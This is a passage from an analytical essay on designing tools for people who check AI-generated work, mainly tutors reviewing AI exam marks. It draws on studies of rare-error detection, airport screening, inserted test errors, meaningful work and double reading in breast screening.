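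People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and co-authors in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show this effect too, so expertise does not prevent it.

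As AI improves, its errors become rarer and therefore easier to miss, but the total number left uncorrected can still fall. If the percentages from the experiment applied to 1,000 AI outputs, an overseer would miss 35 errors if half the outputs were wrong and 3 if 1% were wrong.

Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the rarity of targets explained little more.

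Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably makes people's minds wander and also has a smaller direct effect. The link to mind wandering is less certain than the paper's title suggests. People in the 10% group reported more mind wandering after displays with a target, but there was no clear difference after displays without one, which made up nine tenths of what they saw.

If long runs of correct marks make tutors' minds wander, showing the chosen answers in order of confidence, least confident first, would be a mistake. Most of the errors would come at the beginning, followed by a long run of correct marks when the tutor is already tired. An interface could instead select the 15 least confident marks and 5 others, then show all 20 in random order. It could also hide the confidence scores until the tutor has decided, so that the tutor reads the confident marks just as carefully. These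 suggestions are inferred from studies of people searching for letters, and a designer would need to test them with tutors.

### Breaks, pace and rotation

The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser reports two studies of this limit that are relevant to the prototypes' break reminders. In the first, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour in a laboratory. Some took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the others worked without stopping. Both groups maintained their performance for the full hour, and the breaks made no difference to detection. But the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

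In the second study, screeners at an airport were allowed for four months to work up to 60 minutes at a time. The share of test threats they detected fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. They didn't report more distress than colleagues who followed the 20-minute rule. However, they could stop whenever they felt tired or unfocused, so the longest sessions probably came from people who were still coping well. Buser suggests that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, and notes that screeners differed widely in performance and in how long they wanted to work.

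These results support break reminders mainly as a way to make the work more bearable, and suggest that pace can matter more than duration. An earlier airport study, which Buser reviews, likewise found a decline only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute. That threshold does not apply to written answers, which take longer to check than a bag. But choosing 20 answers instead of 82 slows the pace from about four per minute to one, which may help a tutor more than a break halfway through a rushed session.

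The laboratory study also found that screeners changed how readily they reported a threat depending on how often threats appeared. They did this only after working with the images for a while, even though the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. Telling a tutor that one mark in ten is wrong may therefore have little effect if the tutor has just seen 30 correct marks in a row.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies similar ideas to people who supervise AI agents. It proposes moving them between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and dividing long-running or high-stakes oversight into shifts. Airport screeners already rotate between tasks. At the airport in a later study by Buser's group, they usually changed between four positions about every 20 minutes, so they also dealt with passengers and searched bags by hand. A university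 could combine checking with teaching or with grading some exams from scratch. An interface can remind tutors to switch tasks, but the employer has to provide the other tasks.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests monitoring whether people accept more outputs as they tire. This would be misleading if the interface shows the least confident marks first, because later marks are then more likely to be right and even an alert tutor would accept more of them. Comparing early and late acceptance rates makes sense only if the order is random.

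### Inserting known errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an interface could add some deliberately. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was inserted. The aim is to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance.

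*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, participants looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets raised the detection rate for the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that participants had fewer searches in which they never looked at the target.

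The benefit depended on how similar the inserted targets were to the other targets. In another experiment, when all the inserted targets were one letter, participants became no better at finding the other letter. Inserted targets helped even when participants received no feedback on them, which suggests that they work mainly by making that type of target seem more common. In grading, inserting answers with a missing condition might therefore help tutors notice missing conditions but not arithmetic mistakes. Designers would have to know in advance which errors the AI makes, and tutors may most need help with the errors designers don't know about.

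Inserted errors also take time to check. Suppose 10% of an AI's marks are wrong and a tutor has time for 200 checks. At the students' rate of 68.0%, the tutor finds 13.6 of the 20 errors. If 50 of the 200 checks go to inserted errors, the tutor sees only 150 real marks, which contain 15 errors, and at 75.6% finds 11.3 of them. With this many inserted errors, the tutor finds a larger share of the errors they see but corrects fewer real ones. Airports avoid most of this loss because they have to inspect every bag anyway and insert far fewer threats. Inserted errors are therefore better suited to work where someone must check every output than to work where they check only a small selection.

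Evidence is mixed on whether inserted targets improve detection in professional work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt it may differ in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

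Inserted targets can also lead people to see errors that are not there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and co-authors tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their participants almost never mistook an L for a T. A correct mark is much easier to mistake for a wrong one, especially when strict and lenient graders would give different points.

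The airport system is better established as a measure of performance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who detected more of them were also more likely to catch testers carrying real prohibited items through security. But it took about 100 inserted threats to get a first indication of a screener's performance, and several hundred to get a score reliable enough to have consequences for an individual. A tutor who sees two inserted errors per exam would need 50 exams to reach 100. A university could therefore use the results to see how well its tutors perform as a group, but not to rank them.

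Using the results to judge individuals could also damage tutors' trust in the system. Airport screeners with low scores must complete additional training, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score. The screeners know they are being monitored. Tutors who discovered hidden test errors might reasonably conclude that the university was testing them rather than the AI, so the university should tell them about the errors in advance.

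Inserted errors can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with inserted threats. About a third of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws instead of for threats. Similarly, inserting grading errors that no AI would make could teach tutors to look for the wrong mistakes.

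Inserting fake threats or errors has side effects even when they look real. After finding an inserted threat, an airport screener has to inspect the image again without it. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who encounter threats only through the system may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it has inserted nothing. Grading adds a risk that airports don't have, because a student could receive an altered mark that the tutor missed. The interface would have to restore the original mark before the student sees it. Inserted errors also make the AI look less accurate than it is, so tutors would need separate figures for real and inserted errors to judge how much to rely on it.

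### Enjoyable cases and cases that need checking

The workshop groups wanted to check answers they would enjoy and to find the AI's mistakes, and these aims partly overlap. Faas and colleagues found that checking seemed more engaging when participants focused on extreme or unusual answers, where they also expected more mistakes. A tutor who enjoys puzzles may therefore be drawn to some of the marks that most need checking.

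A tutor with complete freedom will probably check some answers mainly because they are interesting. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* based how closely they checked an AI on the stakes and their confidence in it, but also on the time they had and their interest in the task. Tutors in the longer study used a filter to find the most stimulating conversations, though neither finding means that people ignore what is important. Easy answers can also be pleasant to check because they require little thought, and the AI probably grades most of them correctly. Confident errors can be in answers that look dull.

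In the example with 82 marks, if the tutor replaces the five random marks with five favorites that contain no errors, the tutor finds 4 errors on average instead of 4.3. The bigger problem is that the tutor learns little from favorites about the marks left unread. If the tutor chooses all 20 marks for enjoyment, and enjoyment is unrelated to where the errors are, the average drops to about 2.

An interface could therefore fix which 20 marks the tutor must check but let the tutor change the suggested order and add others if there is time. The tutor could look at a funny answer after three tedious ones, and the required sample would still be random. Tutors might put off the marks they least like checking and run out of time. A progress bar that counts only the 20 required marks would show how many are left.

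Some checking will remain unpleasant, such as looking for students who received too many points. A tutor who always does this may start to avoid it. Tutors who share an exam could each check some generous marks and some harsh ones.

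## Letting experts see that their checking matters

A tutor who checks a well-chosen sample of 20 AI marks and corrects four has done useful work but may see no sign of it. Each corrected mark disappears from the screen when the next answer appears. In Hackman and Oldham's model, motivation depends on finding the work meaningful and learning its results, and checking an AI can make both harder.

### How checking loses its meaning

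The AI often takes over the part of the work that the expert valued. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 202 American workers rated 171 tasks they knew well. Ranjit and colleagues used patents to estimate each task's exposure to AI, meaning whether AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up substantially. Workers associated the most exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and meeting people in person. They rated the tasks as they are today, so the study shows what people could lose but does not measure a loss.

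*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that a passive role early in creative work can lower both workers' satisfaction and the quality of the result. Stronger writers may suffer more than weaker ones when the AI does the early work. The same could be true of experienced graders, since the new job leaves more of their skill unused.

In 2025, Wu and co-authors studied how working with generative AI affects intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake. *The Signal in the Satisfaction Gap*, a newsletter from the company TinyFish, summarizes what appears to be this research. It reports that among 3,500 workers, AI improved output quality, but intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%. Its explanation is that the AI handled the demanding parts, which had made the work stimulating. These workers still produced something with the AI, whereas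 an overseer may only read its output.

Most outputs also need no change. In the earlier example with 82 marks, a tutor who read them all would leave 74 as they were. Those 74 checks are useful, but a mark that a tutor has read and accepted looks the same as one nobody has opened. When the tutor does correct a mark, they usually can't see the effect. One extra point may decide whether a student passes, or it may change nothing.

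Some experts may doubt that the task needed doing at all. Ghia (2026) analyzed ratings by 202 workers on 171 tasks and found that people most wanted to hand over the tasks they considered pointless, and thought these tasks required less human oversight. They may be right about the oversight if a task seems pointless because little depends on it. But if an employer automates such a task, the people who used to do it will probably have little enthusiasm for checking the output.

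Meaning also depends on what other people think the expert contributes. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024, eight each from IT, healthcare and service jobs such as waiting tables. The IT and healthcare workers expected AI to improve their working hours but harm their social image, because others would wrongly believe that it did most of their work. The service workers did not expect better hours, but thought that working with AI would raise their status. The participants were all predicting the effects of an AI they imagined, and few of the healthcare and service workers had used AI at work.

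Ghosh and colleagues also review earlier experiments on the AI's role, including *The Soul of Work* (Sadeghian et al., 2024), which found that people considered a job more meaningful when they saw the AI as a teammate and less meaningful when they saw it as their superior. An oversight interface can unintentionally make the AI the superior, for instance if the AI assigns the cases and the tutor has to justify every disagreement.

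Faas and colleagues note that existing design guidelines recommend leaving enjoyable tasks to people, but argue that automation can be justified in high-risk work, for example because it is safer. The interface then has to give the expert another way to contribute.

### Borderline cases

Participants in the co-design workshops found meaning in preventing students from failing unfairly. This most directly suggests a separate area of the screen for borderline cases, where a small error could change the outcome.

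Suppose students need 50 points to pass, and the AI's total is usually within two points of what a careful grader would give. A student with 85 points will pass whether or not a tutor reads the exam. For a student with 48 to 51 points, a two-point error could decide the result. If 12 of 200 students are in this range, the tutor can open those 12 exams knowing why each one deserves attention.

The participants' designs focused on students just below the pass threshold. With these designs, a tutor could correct an unfair fail at 49 points but would miss an unearned pass at 51. A university may decide that an unfair fail is worse than an unearned pass, but it should make that decision deliberately. The range of scores tutors check also has to match the size of the AI's errors. If the AI is sometimes ten points off, tutors should also check a student with 42 points.

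A tutor who sees only borderline cases may find the work harder to bear. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Waardenburg of an organization that automated its simple customer service requests. Employees spent more time on emotional support, which they found meaningful, but they missed the easy requests that had given them a break. A few straightforward exams among the borderline ones could give the tutor the same kind of break, and would also help the tutor remember what a normal answer looks like.

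### Counts of what changed

Faas and colleagues suggest showing overseers how many of the AI's errors they found and how many students passed because of their checking. These figures would let overseers see the effect of their corrections, which is otherwise invisible to them. They are also easy to produce, because the system already has the AI's original mark and can calculate what would have happened without the overseer.

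However, such counts only reward changes. If a tutor reads 12 borderline exams and rightly changes none of them, the display shows zero. If the university then buys a better AI, the tutor's numbers will fall even if they check as carefully as before. Sterz and colleagues warned that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override correct outputs in order to feel needed, and a counter that rises with every override gives them another reason to do so. A count of students who passed also never rises when a tutor corrects an overly generous mark.

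A fairer display would also count the exams the tutor has checked closely and confirmed. The tutor could raise this count just by clicking, as with a progress bar, so it is better used as information for the tutor than as a target set by the university.

### What a re-evaluation altered

Tutors who can ask the AI to regrade answers with new instructions need to see the results. Faas and colleagues propose showing statistics, such as the distribution of points, that update as soon as the AI has regraded the tests. The tutor would then see how one instruction affects the whole exam, often more than a single correction would.

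A distribution alone can hide mistakes. In the earlier example, 12 answers had the same incomplete condition, but nine received one point and three received none. Suppose the tutor tells the AI to award one point for this condition in every case. Three marks should rise from 0 to 1. If the AI also misreads the instruction and lowers three other marks from 1 to 0, six marks change but the distribution of points stays the same, so a tutor who sees only the distribution would conclude that no marks had changed.

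The interface should therefore list each answer whose mark changed, with the old and new points side by side. In this example, the tutor would expect three changes, see six, and open the three unexpected ones. The list shows the tutor what the instruction changed and provides a short, well-targeted set of marks to check.

### Comments to the person affected

Three of the four groups wanted to add something of their own for the student, such as helpful feedback, a motivational comment or a smiley. Unlike the other displays, this lets tutors contribute when the AI's mark is correct. It also draws on their knowledge of how students learn, so they use a wider variety of skills.

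Comments take time, however. If a tutor has 20 minutes for 20 answers and spends a minute on each of five comments, only 15 minutes remain for checking. The university has to decide whether the comments justify the lost checking time. Comments are also one-way unless students can respond, and the tutors in the three-month study still had doubts about their impact even though they could write to students. A "this helped" button would give tutors some evidence, although students may press it out of politeness or not at all.

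Faas and colleagues did not test any of these displays. There is better evidence on the idea behind them, that people work harder when they know whom their work helps.

### Labeling cells with and without a purpose

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested this on work that resembles checking. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Workers had to click on the center of each of the 90 cells in an image, which took about five minutes. They received 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second and so on, down to 2 cents, and could stop at any time. They did not know they were in an experiment.

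The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group learned that they were marking tumor cells to help cancer researchers, who thanked them for it. Another marked "objects of interest" without learning why. The third group did the same unexplained task, but the researchers told them that nobody would record their labels.

| Result | Medical purpose | No stated purpose | Labels discarded |
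|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Rating of how meaningful the task was (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Stating a medical purpose mainly increased the amount of work done. Significantly more people took part than in the group with no stated purpose, and significantly more labeled at least five images. Their accuracy was not significantly higher in the main analysis (an estimated difference of 0.7 percentage points). Among Americans, it was about 4 points higher, but only borderline significant.

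Telling people their labels would be discarded had the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy by about 7 points without significantly changing how many images they labeled. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that people had no reason to place labels carefully if nobody would look at them. This explanation is simpler than the idea that people work carelessly when a task feels meaningless. It also fits the ratings, because people whose labels were discarded found the task hardly less meaningful than people who were given no purpose did. However, only people who finished the task and answered the survey gave ratings, and those most bothered by the warning had probably left.

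For an overseer, quantity is the number of outputs they read and quality is the share of errors they notice. If a sense of purpose leads a tutor to read 30 marks instead of 20 with the same care, they will find more errors. But in the experiment, workers' accuracy after their tenth image was 14 points lower than on their first five. Careless workers may have carried on for longer, or people may have become tired or rushed. A university that motivates tutors to read more should check whether they still notice the same share of errors.

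The result about discarded labels may be more relevant to oversight than the one about cancer research. It suggests that tutors who believe the university ignores their corrections will keep going through the marks, but less carefully. Showing tutors that someone uses their corrections could prevent this, even if it does not make them more careful than usual.

### Meeting someone the work helps

A person who benefits from the work can also give it a purpose. *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with 39 paid callers who asked university alumni for donations. Some of the money funded scholarships, but callers never met the students who received them.

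During a ten-minute break, 17 callers read a letter from a scholarship student and then talked with him for five minutes. Another 12 read the same letter and discussed it among themselves. The other ten did neither. The organization recorded each caller's time on the phone and the donations they obtained for a week before the break and for another week a month after it.

| Group | Minutes on the phone, before and after | Donations, before and after |
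|---|---|---|
| Letter and meeting | 108 → 261 | $186 → $503 |
| Letter only | 143 → 147 | $252 → $254 |
| Neither | 120 → 179 | $232 → $261 |

After meeting the student, callers spent 2.4 times as long on the phone and raised 2.7 times as much money as before. Callers who had not met the student showed no statistically significant increase. Dividing average donations by average minutes gives about $1.73 per minute before the meeting and $1.93 after it, so most of the additional money came from working longer. The effect in the labeling experiment was also mainly on the quantity of work.

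Such a large effect from five minutes of conversation calls for some caution. The groups were small, and assignment to the meeting group was not fully random, because it depended on who was working when the student was available. The callers also earned more when they raised more, and they may have reacted to the surprise of a visitor.

The letter, which is the closest thing in this experiment to a message on a screen, had no measurable effect. With 12 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. But designers should not assume that a thank-you note in the interface will work as well as a meeting.

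A laboratory experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Thirty students edited two job application letters for another student, "Eric". All of them read a form with his photograph and a paragraph about his trouble paying for college. Half had also chatted with him for about four minutes beforehand, on subjects such as courses and the weather. Those who had chatted with him spent an average of 31 minutes on the letters, compared with 24 for the others, and the difference was linked to a stronger feeling that they were helping him. Grant and colleagues did not measure how much the letters improved.

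In another experiment, with 122 students, Eric stood at the door without speaking. The researchers also varied whether he needed the job to stay in school or wanted extra spending money. They expected contact to matter only when the job was important to him, and the effect of contact on how long people worked did depend on the job's importance. If this holds for grading, meeting students will do little to motivate tutors who check practice exercises that don't count toward a grade.

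*A field experiment on the impact of beneficiary contact* (2021) points out that earlier research on such contact covered students, call center workers and volunteers. Experts may respond differently. A tutor who teaches a weekly class already knows the people whose exams an AI is grading, so meeting them adds little. A meeting could do more for someone who checks outputs without any contact with the people affected. The meeting also has to go well. Grant and colleagues cite research in which hostile or ungrateful contact exhausted employees, and a tutor is quite likely to meet students who have come to complain about a grade.

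### Patients' photographs

Many radiologists have little contact with patients (RSNA, *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail*, 2008). They examine an image and write a report, so their work is closer to checking AI outputs than fundraising is. In Turner and Hadas-Halpern's *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination* (2008), 267 patients at one hospital agreed to be photographed before a CT scan. The photograph appeared automatically when a radiologist opened the patient's file.

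All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy and read the scans more meticulously. Three months later, the researchers showed them 30 of the scans again without the photographs. All 30 contained incidental findings, meaning conditions unrelated to the reason for the scan. In 80% of cases, the radiologists did not report these findings the second time.

This figure is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers chose scans on which radiologists had reported something the first time. Suppose photographs have no effect, and a radiologist mentions a certain kind of minor finding only 20% of the time, purely by chance. If the radiologist rereads the scans on which they mentioned the finding, they will leave it out 80% of the time.

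AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008) describes a larger comparison that avoids part of this problem by varying the order. For 32 scans, radiologists saw the photograph at the first reading but not at the second, three months later, and their reports shrank from 55.3 words to 49.1. For 38 scans, they saw it only at the second reading, and the reports grew from 42.4 words to 62.0. If the two effects add up, the photograph accounts for about 13 words and the second reading for about 7. Radiologists also noted an average of 4.0 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.7 without.

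So the photographs probably changed the reports, but they may not have improved them, because a longer report with more findings is not necessarily better for the patient. Louis Wetzel, a professor of radiology, and others also asked in the Daily Herald whether the result might be a "novelty effect" that would wear off once photographs became routine.

Turner's study linked photographs to more recommendations, but a later study linked them to fewer. *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (2024) covered 60,543 reports on head and neck scans. For 18% of them, the patient's record included a photograph when the radiologist signed the report. The odds that a report recommended further imaging were 15% lower with a photograph. Since 7.5% of all reports contained such a recommendation, that means roughly 66 recommendations per 1,000 reports with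 a photograph and 77 without. The two studies counted different kinds of recommendations, and the later one only observed which records had a photograph, so patients with and without one may have differed in other ways. It also did not establish whether fewer recommendations meant better or worse care.

Krupinski, Applegate and colleagues, in *Impact of patient photos on visual search during radiograph interpretation*, tracked the eyes of ten radiologists as they checked the position of tubes on 21 chest X-rays. The radiologists spent less time looking at the X-ray when a photograph of the patient was on the screen. A display that reminds experts of the person affected can draw their attention away from what they are checking.

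Photographs have a clearer benefit when they contain information the radiologist needs. In *A Multi-observer Study of the Effect of Including Point-of-care Patient Photographs*, the odds of noticing that an X-ray belonged to the wrong patient were 11.5 times as high with a photograph. *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* mentions a preliminary study in which photographs also seemed to help radiologists assess lines and tubes. Neither benefit requires empathy, and Turner's photographs may have worked the same way, since some of them showed physical signs of disease.

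A photograph can also introduce prejudice. The Daily Herald describes a Black girl whose doctors failed for years to recognize the cause of her cough and fever. When she was eight, a radiologist who had never met her noticed her chest X-ray. To avoid similar prejudice, many universities hide students' names from graders. An interface for tutors could make the stakes clear by showing that a student is one point short of passing, without identifying the student.

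### An honest display of impact

In several of these experiments, people felt that their work mattered even though it had little or no effect. Chandler and Kapelner used ten edited images in which they already knew where every cell was, so the labels were of little use to cancer research. One worker still wrote, "I felt it was a privilege to work on something so important." Eric was an actor who needed no help with his applications. In the drone experiment, people with several buttons found the task more meaningful than people with one did, even after a round in which no button could save the drone.

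An employer could use the same effect to keep people content in a pointless job. For example, a university could show tutors grateful messages and rising counters while ignoring their corrections. This would be dishonest, and it would hide a failure of oversight from the people best placed to report it, because tutors who feel useful have less reason to complain that their corrections have no effect. If they found out, the experiment with discarded labels suggests they would become less careful.

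A display can also mislead by accident. The physicians who edited notes from Google's diagnostic AI made its diagnoses worse more often than better, yet an edit counter would have shown every change as a contribution. An accurate display needs some evidence that a change was an improvement.

One way to measure whether a tutor's checking improves the AI's marks is to have another grader mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the AI's marks or the tutor's. Suppose the sample contains 40 answers whose AI marks a tutor has checked. The tutor changed 10 of the marks, and the other grader agrees with the tutor on 7 of these and with the AI on 3. Of the 30 marks the tutor left alone, the other grader agrees with 28.

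| | Marks the second grader agrees with |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 31 of 40 |
| AI after the tutor's check | 35 of 40 |

The display should show the tutor that a colleague agreed with 7 of the tutor's 10 changes, that checking raised the number of agreed marks from 31 to 35, and that 2 of the marks left alone may be wrong. Showing only "You corrected 10 marks" would be more flattering but less accurate. If two of the changes decided whether a student passed, the display should count them whether the student passed or failed. The tutor can then see that the checking made a difference and where to improve.

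The second grader can also be wrong, especially on answers that strict and lenient graders would mark differently, so the tutor should be able to open the disputed answers and respond. As with inserted errors, a sample this small is better for judging tutors as a group than individually.

Some effects of checking take longer to appear or are harder to attribute. A student might have appealed and won the missing point without the tutor's help. If a student does better in the next exam after a tutor's comment, nobody knows how the student would have done without it. The interface can still report what happened, such as that the student read the comment, without claiming that the tutor caused the improvement.

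An accurate display will sometimes show that checking changes almost nothing, and the university should find out why. If the AI is nearly always right, tutors could check a smaller sample and spend the time saved on teaching. If the AI makes many errors that tutors miss, the tutors need better information or more time. A more encouraging screen would make that problem harder to see.

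## Working with colleagues and with the AI

Another grader's verdict gives a tutor feedback but doesn't make the work less solitary. All four workshop groups wanted some kind of contact while they checked AI outputs. Some of their prototypes helped overseers talk to each other, and others presented the AI as a colleague.

### The Board of Shame and the penguin

One programming group designed a "Board of Shame" where tutors could show each other funny or creative answers. It works like a bookmark button, but one member said that with this name they would "for sure bookmark every weird edge-case", and another expected it to be extremely motivating. Other participants added student identifiers so two tutors could discuss the same answer later, even away from the screen. Both features serve the need for relatedness. The board also gives tutors a reason to look for unusual answers, on which participants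 expected the AI to make more mistakes.

Both psychology groups gave the AI a character. One designed a chatbot with a human name and appearance because its members wanted to feel connected. The other drew a penguin that dances or smiles when a good answer is on the screen, mainly to make the task more fun. Three of the four groups also wanted to discuss results with the AI to understand its marks, improve the grading and share responsibility.

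Not everyone wants this kind of contact, as the group with the penguin pointed out, and the participants who did had different reasons. A face adds no useful information for a tutor who wants to know why an answer received no points, but a tutor who checks alone all afternoon may want one. Only the group with the Board of Shame didn't ask for an AI colleague, perhaps because its members expected to keep each other company.

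### What shared cases can do

Shared cases could also help tutors apply the same standard. Suppose someone posts the answer about the function "bar" with the incomplete condition, and the tutors agree to give it 1 point. Students who made this mistake would then get the same mark whoever checks their exam. Over time the board would build up precedents, and new tutors could learn the standard from those rather than from the AI.

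However, tutors would post what amuses them, so the collection would underrepresent less funny cases such as incomplete conditions. A second button for answers that are hard to judge would probably collect more useful cases.

A board can also spread mistakes. If a tutor misjudges an answer and posts the mark, colleagues may copy it, and a mistake that would have harmed one student may affect a dozen. The interface could reduce this risk by showing colleagues the answer but hiding all marks, including the AI's and the tutor's, until several people have entered their own.

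Students write exam answers for only a grader to read. An identifier that helps two tutors find the same answer can also reveal who wrote it. A random code for each answer would let tutors find it without identifying the student, provided that only the examinations office could match codes to names. Tutors might still recognize a student's handwriting or an example from their own class, so the board should show typed text, and only to tutors of that course. A less mocking name for the board would also be wise, although the original name was part of what made the idea motivating.

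### Two people checking the same item

In British breast screening, two readers examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. When they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, and some centers arbitrate every recall. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing the second reader with an AI. The researchers used past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centers and knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. Pairs of readers discussed the cases that needed arbitration.

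In the table, a woman counts as recalled before arbitration if either reader wanted to recall her.

| Women recalled, before → after arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 women without cancer | 87 → 35 | 118 → 32 |
| With a cancer originally found at this screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| With a cancer that caused symptoms before the next screening | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
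| With a cancer found at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

The pairs removed most of the false alarms, but also most of the AI's advantage on cancers that the original readers had missed or could not yet see. They overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Some of these decisions were reasonable. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. But in 24 of them it had marked only the cancer.

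Before arbitration, readers at the two centers differed in how readily they called women back for further tests. Afterwards, the difference disappeared. This does not establish that discussion taught the readers a common standard, because the initial difference arose from the centers' different rules about which cases go to arbitration.

Overseers who see a colleague's verdict may also simply follow it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after an AI or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas on them. Across 1,760 readings, they caught 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed and removed 193 of 394 false alarms. They also added 55 false alarms and dismissed 13 correct marks, all made by the AI.

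When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI rather than a human. Sossavi and colleagues think the radiologists examined the AI's opinions more critically. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognize, since the radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcifications but only 21% of those about benign masses. But radiologists also corrected the AI more often when they knew it was an AI (19.1% of cases) than when they didn't (13.6%), and the researchers chose at random when to reveal this. An interface that makes the AI look like a human colleague could therefore remove a useful reason to doubt it. The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer and readers may be less vigilant.

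People can keep their opinions independent by waiting to see each other's. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a center that pairs inexperienced readers with experienced ones and hides the AI's result from both. If the AI would recall a woman but neither reader would, two or three senior readers look at the area the AI marked. Two tutors could similarly mark a borderline exam separately and discuss it only if they disagree.

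Discussion can also affect how a group uses an AI. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which teams made decisions with the help of an algorithm. The experiment could not compare teams with individuals, but it found greater gains in fairness in larger teams. Observations also suggested that team members encouraged each other to keep using the tool. Such encouragement is helpful when the tool is good, but it could spread overreliance on a bad one.

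Checking everything twice takes a lot of time. In the earlier example, 8 of the 82 marks are wrong. Suppose two tutors can each check 20 marks, and each notices 70% of the errors in the marks they check. If they check different marks at random, they find about 2.7 errors on average. If they independently check the same 20, together they notice 91% of the errors in those marks but find only about 1.8. Double checking therefore makes most sense for borderline exams, where a missed error matters most, and for a small sample that shows whether tutors apply the same standard.

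### An AI with a name and a face

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether people check work less carefully when they think of the AI as an employee. They gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. The documents were identical, but some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from a human employee named Alex.

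Across all the managers, these descriptions made no significant difference. But the AI employee did have an effect on managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, who made up 23% of the managers in an initial survey. Their accuracy fell from 0.44 with the AI tool to about 0.37 with the AI employee, ALEX-3, on a score that combines the share of errors they found with the share of their objections that were right. The share who requested an additional review rose from 50% to about 72%. They also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI. The human employee did not have these effects.

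In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles draws an analogy to people who call their spreadsheet Steve and might eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes one manager's organization that already does something similar with an agent named Kevin.

These results are preliminary, and the group in which the label mattered was small, with perhaps 60 people per description. Besides giving the AI a name, the description placed ALEX-3 on the manager's team for six months, so a university that only names its grading software may see no effect. The risk seems greater if the university also treats the software as a member of staff.

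A friendly manner can also lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. A chatbot with a warm or neutral style suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often, although they were free to look them up. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never. The participants were not overseeing work in their own field, so experts may be harder to sway.

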